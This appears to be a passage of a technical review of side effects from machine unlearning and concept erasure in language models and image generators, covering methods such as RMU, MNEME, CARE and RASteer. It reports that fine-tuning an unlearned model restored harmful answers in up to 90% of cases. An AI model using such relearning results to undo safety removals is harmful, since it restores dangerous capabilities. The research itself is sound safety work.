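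The results also depended heavily on chance. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time training all of the model's weights. Scores on keyword questions averaged 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the original model. Any forecast made from the original model would be the same for all three seeds, so it couldn't predict the differences between them.

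Adding known failures to the retain set partly fixed those questions but did not help with others. In three rounds, the researchers added 600 questions found by search to the retain set, repeated the unlearning and searched again. Each time, the model failed 87% to 95% of the newly found questions. Training the unlearned model on the failed questions afterwards worked better, but it also brought back harmful answers, whose share rose from 0% to 10% with ordinary training and to 90% when the model was trained to imitate the original.

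### Comparing features before and after

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which subjects unlearning has affected without testing the model on each one. Its method, MNEME, runs about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and the unlearned model and records the activations of one layer. It then trains a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that represents both models' activations with one shared set of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If the vector is long for the original model and short for the unlearned one, unlearning has suppressed the feature. A language model then assigns the feature to a subject based on the texts that activate it most.

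Kassem and colleagues used RMU to remove dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge from three language models. They compared the subjects MNEME identified as affected with those in which the models' MMLU scores had fallen. MNEME was right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random choices. GPT-4o did much worse than MNEME when used to predict the affected subjects from their connection with the unlearned material.

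The accuracy may overstate how well MNEME works, because the unlearning results don't show how often it named an unaffected subject. In a separate experiment that trained a model to be unconditionally obedient, the published scores imply that every item on the answer list was affected. MNEME scored 82% there, but a method that named every item would have scored 100%.

Although the paper describes its method as predicting side effects, the method needs the unlearned model, so it can't replace a forecast made before unlearning. It could help an engineer decide what to put on the list for the next forecast. GPT-4o's poor result suggests judging by subject names is not enough. A forecast from the original model's activations might have done better, but Kassem and colleagues didn't try one.

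### Vague answers and intruding topics

Some side effects change how a model answers, whatever the subject. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an automatic search for such changes. It works in four steps:

1. Group similar prompts together and have both versions of a model answer them.
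2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe how the two versions differ.
3. Give this description to another language model, which scores new answers by how well they fit each version without knowing which version wrote them.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

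As a check, the researchers instructed a model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. The search recovered the persona every time, even when the prompts were about other topics.

They then applied it to a version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. Prompts about values and personality produced 135 descriptions, none of which passed the test. When the prompts were the beginnings of sentences about people and other entities, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague or generic answers, and assigned people to the wrong roles.

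The effect was mild. The average AUROC for the descriptions that passed was 0.59, and the highest was 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50.

A list of kept concepts could have included the people in these prompts, and a probe might have detected them just as well after unlearning as before. Unlearning damaged the model's tendency to give specific, complete answers, which is hard to label as a concept in a set of texts. An engineer could measure this tendency separately, for example by counting blanks, but would first have to suspect that unlearning could damage it.

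The search found a different problem in Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital. A test with only yes-or-no answers had found almost no change. The tolerance formula predicts how much information about a kept concept disappears, not whether a topic will appear where it doesn't belong.

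The knowledge holes also differed by unlearning method. Ko and colleagues had answers to the searched questions rated from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The answers averaged 1.0 for fluency and 1.2 for relevance after GAKL, and 2.7 for fluency but only 1.1 for relevance after LLMU. When asked about losing weight, the LLMU model wrote about the smell of freedom and Cuban sugarcane. LLMU trains the model to give random answers to harmful questions, which may explain why it also gave irrelevant answers to other questions.

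### Distorted images and misplaced attributes

Erasure also damaged image generators in ways that recognition tests hardly show. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score images of kept concepts for visible distortions, with higher scores meaning fewer distortions. When UCE erased "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4. MACE and AdvUnlearn, which harmed recognition much more on the benchmark, scored 73.5 and 74.6. UCE's images therefore usually showed the right object but were about as distorted as those from the other two methods.

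Eleven participants compared images from the original model and the UCE models. They generally preferred the originals for overall quality and found them less distorted, but their preferences were closer to neutral when they judged which image better matched the label.

Erasing more concepts sometimes reduced the distortions. For similar-looking objects, the average score was 71.9 when the researchers erased one concept, 78.3 when they also erased its synonyms, and 71.4 when they also erased unrelated concepts. In the tolerance formula, erasing an additional concept can never reduce the loss. The result doesn't contradict the formula, which concerns information rather than image quality, but it shows that this rule doesn't hold for distortions.

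Saha and colleagues found another side effect, which they call attribute leakage. When a prompt includes an erased object with an attribute and an object that was kept, the attribute often moves to the kept object. For example, after "bench" was erased, a model asked for a wooden bench and a bird often drew a wooden bird. The researchers used CLIP to check for leakage and found it in 35% of the original model's images and in 52% to 61% of images after erasure.

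No correlation between benches and birds would have predicted that erasing the bench would make the bird wooden. The model can still draw birds and wooden things, and a test that only checks for a bird would count the image as a success. Successful erasure may directly cause this leakage, because once the bench is missing, the bird is the only thing left in the prompt for "wooden" to describe. The model's attention maps fit this explanation, since the image area linked to "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird.

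### Erasers that take overlap into account

If overlap causes much of the damage to kept concepts, an eraser that avoids the shared part of the target's direction should do less harm. Two methods from 2026 test this idea. Both edit activations, not weights, in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, improve on an eraser called AdaVD, which deletes the target's own direction t. Their method, CARE, records the vectors of about six kept concepts, called anchors, and deletes this direction instead:

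d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here B is the table of the M anchors' vectors, I is the identity matrix, and γ is an adjustable constant. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the anchors share. With a very large γ, CARE is the same as AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d becomes the part of t that a regression on the anchors leaves unexplained.

For example, suppose there is one anchor, its vector and t both have length one, and their cosine is 0.8. Deleting each direction completely would then remove these shares of squared length:

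| Direction deleted | Removed from the target | Removed from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| t, as in AdaVD | 100% | 64% |
| CARE, γ = 0.2 | 58% | 5% |
| CARE, γ close to 0 | 36% | 0% |

The 36% in the last row is the target's tolerance given the anchor. In this example, protecting the anchor completely leaves nearly two thirds of the target in place.

In practice, this didn't usually weaken the erasure. When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, the CLIP score for how well the images matched his name fell from 30.8 to 20.7 with AdaVD and to 18.4 with CARE. Removing the part of a face that is specific to one person may be enough to make it unrecognisable, even if a probe could still identify the person from the activations.

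The researchers measured damage to kept concepts by FID, the distance between two sets of images in an image classifier's feature space. A lower FID means the edited model's images are more like the original model's. After Bruce Lee was erased, the FID for Tom Cruise was 13.1 with AdaVD and 5.9 with CARE. CARE had the lower FID in 27 of the 29 comparisons in which a single character, artist or celebrity was erased. Across all 29, the median change was a 16% reduction, and the changes ranged from a 55% reduction to a 5% increase.

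Comparing values of γ gives another estimate of how much damage CARE avoids. At γ = 0.05, CARE barely erased Bruce Lee, but FID for Tom Cruise was still 4.1, compared with 6.5 at CARE's usual setting and 11.7 with AdaVD. If 4.1 is the damage that protecting the anchors can't prevent, CARE avoided about two thirds of the rest of AdaVD's damage. The same calculation for erasing Melania Trump, with Anne Hathaway as the kept concept, also gives about two thirds. These are only two pairs, and FID is not a linear measure of damage.

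With anchors closely related to Bruce Lee, FID for Tom Cruise rose from 6.5 to 10.0 and the erasure was weaker. The overlap explanation doesn't account for the rise in FID, because it predicts that these anchors would protect Tom Cruise at least as well as other anchors. Upman and colleagues suggest that closely related anchors absorb the target's direction, which would explain the weaker erasure but not the higher FID.

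### Overlap as a control setting

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, measure the overlap explicitly. Let f be the target's direction, scaled to length one, and let the columns of U be perpendicular directions that span those of the kept concepts. The overlap is

o = ‖Uᵀf‖²

This is the R² from regressing f on the kept directions without subtracting means, so 1 − o is the target's tolerance. RASteer removes a fraction 1 − o of the shared part of f, scales the result back to length one and uses it for the erasure. The share of the new direction that still overlaps with the kept concepts is

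o³ / (1 − o + o³)

RASteer reduces an overlap of 20% to 1%, but one of 80% only to 72%, so it protects the kept concepts least where the overlap is greatest. The researchers chose this rule because removing the whole shared part can leave the target recognisable, as happened with the cartoon dog Snoopy.

The method is closely related to an earlier one, CASteer, which uses the target's direction unchanged. When the video game character Sonic was the target and Snoopy was a kept concept, 65% of the activations for Snoopy triggered CASteer's rule for deciding where to edit. The table shows the FID of the kept concepts in two other experiments.

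| Erased | Kept | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | 180 | 82 |
| Snoopy | SpongeBob | 135 | 84 |
| Snoopy | Pikachu | 66 | 46 |
| Van Gogh | Picasso | 200 | 79 |
| Van Gogh | Rembrandt | 143 | 101 |
| Van Gogh | Hokusai | 122 | 79 |

RASteer lowered FID by 29% to 60% and also erased Snoopy more thoroughly. Without the correction for overlap, FID for Mickey Mouse was 171, so the correction accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Overlap therefore explains a substantial part of the damage to these concepts, though much of the change in the images remains.

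This was an easy test, because the kept concepts in the table were the ones RASteer was set to protect. For erasing nudity, these were only a person, a dog, a car, a pizza, a train and a bench. Wu and colleagues then generated images from captions of everyday photographs. FID was 17.8 with CASteer and 17.5 with RASteer, a much smaller improvement than in the table. A measure that compares the images one by one fell from 0.351 with CASteer to 0.304 with RASteer.

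Amara and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained an eraser to preserve chosen concepts. When they erased "cat", adding tigers and panthers to the preserved concepts improved the images of similar animals, but adding houses, elephants and boats didn't prevent distortions. Some distortions remained even with the similar animals, and cats began to reappear as the researchers added more similar animals.

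None of these experiments tests whether overlap can rank the kept concepts by how much erasure damages them. RASteer's o compares the target with all the kept concepts together, so it has one value per layer and step. To test whether overlap predicts which character is damaged most by erasing Snoopy, Wu and colleagues would have had to calculate it separately for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu and compare each value with the change in that character's images.
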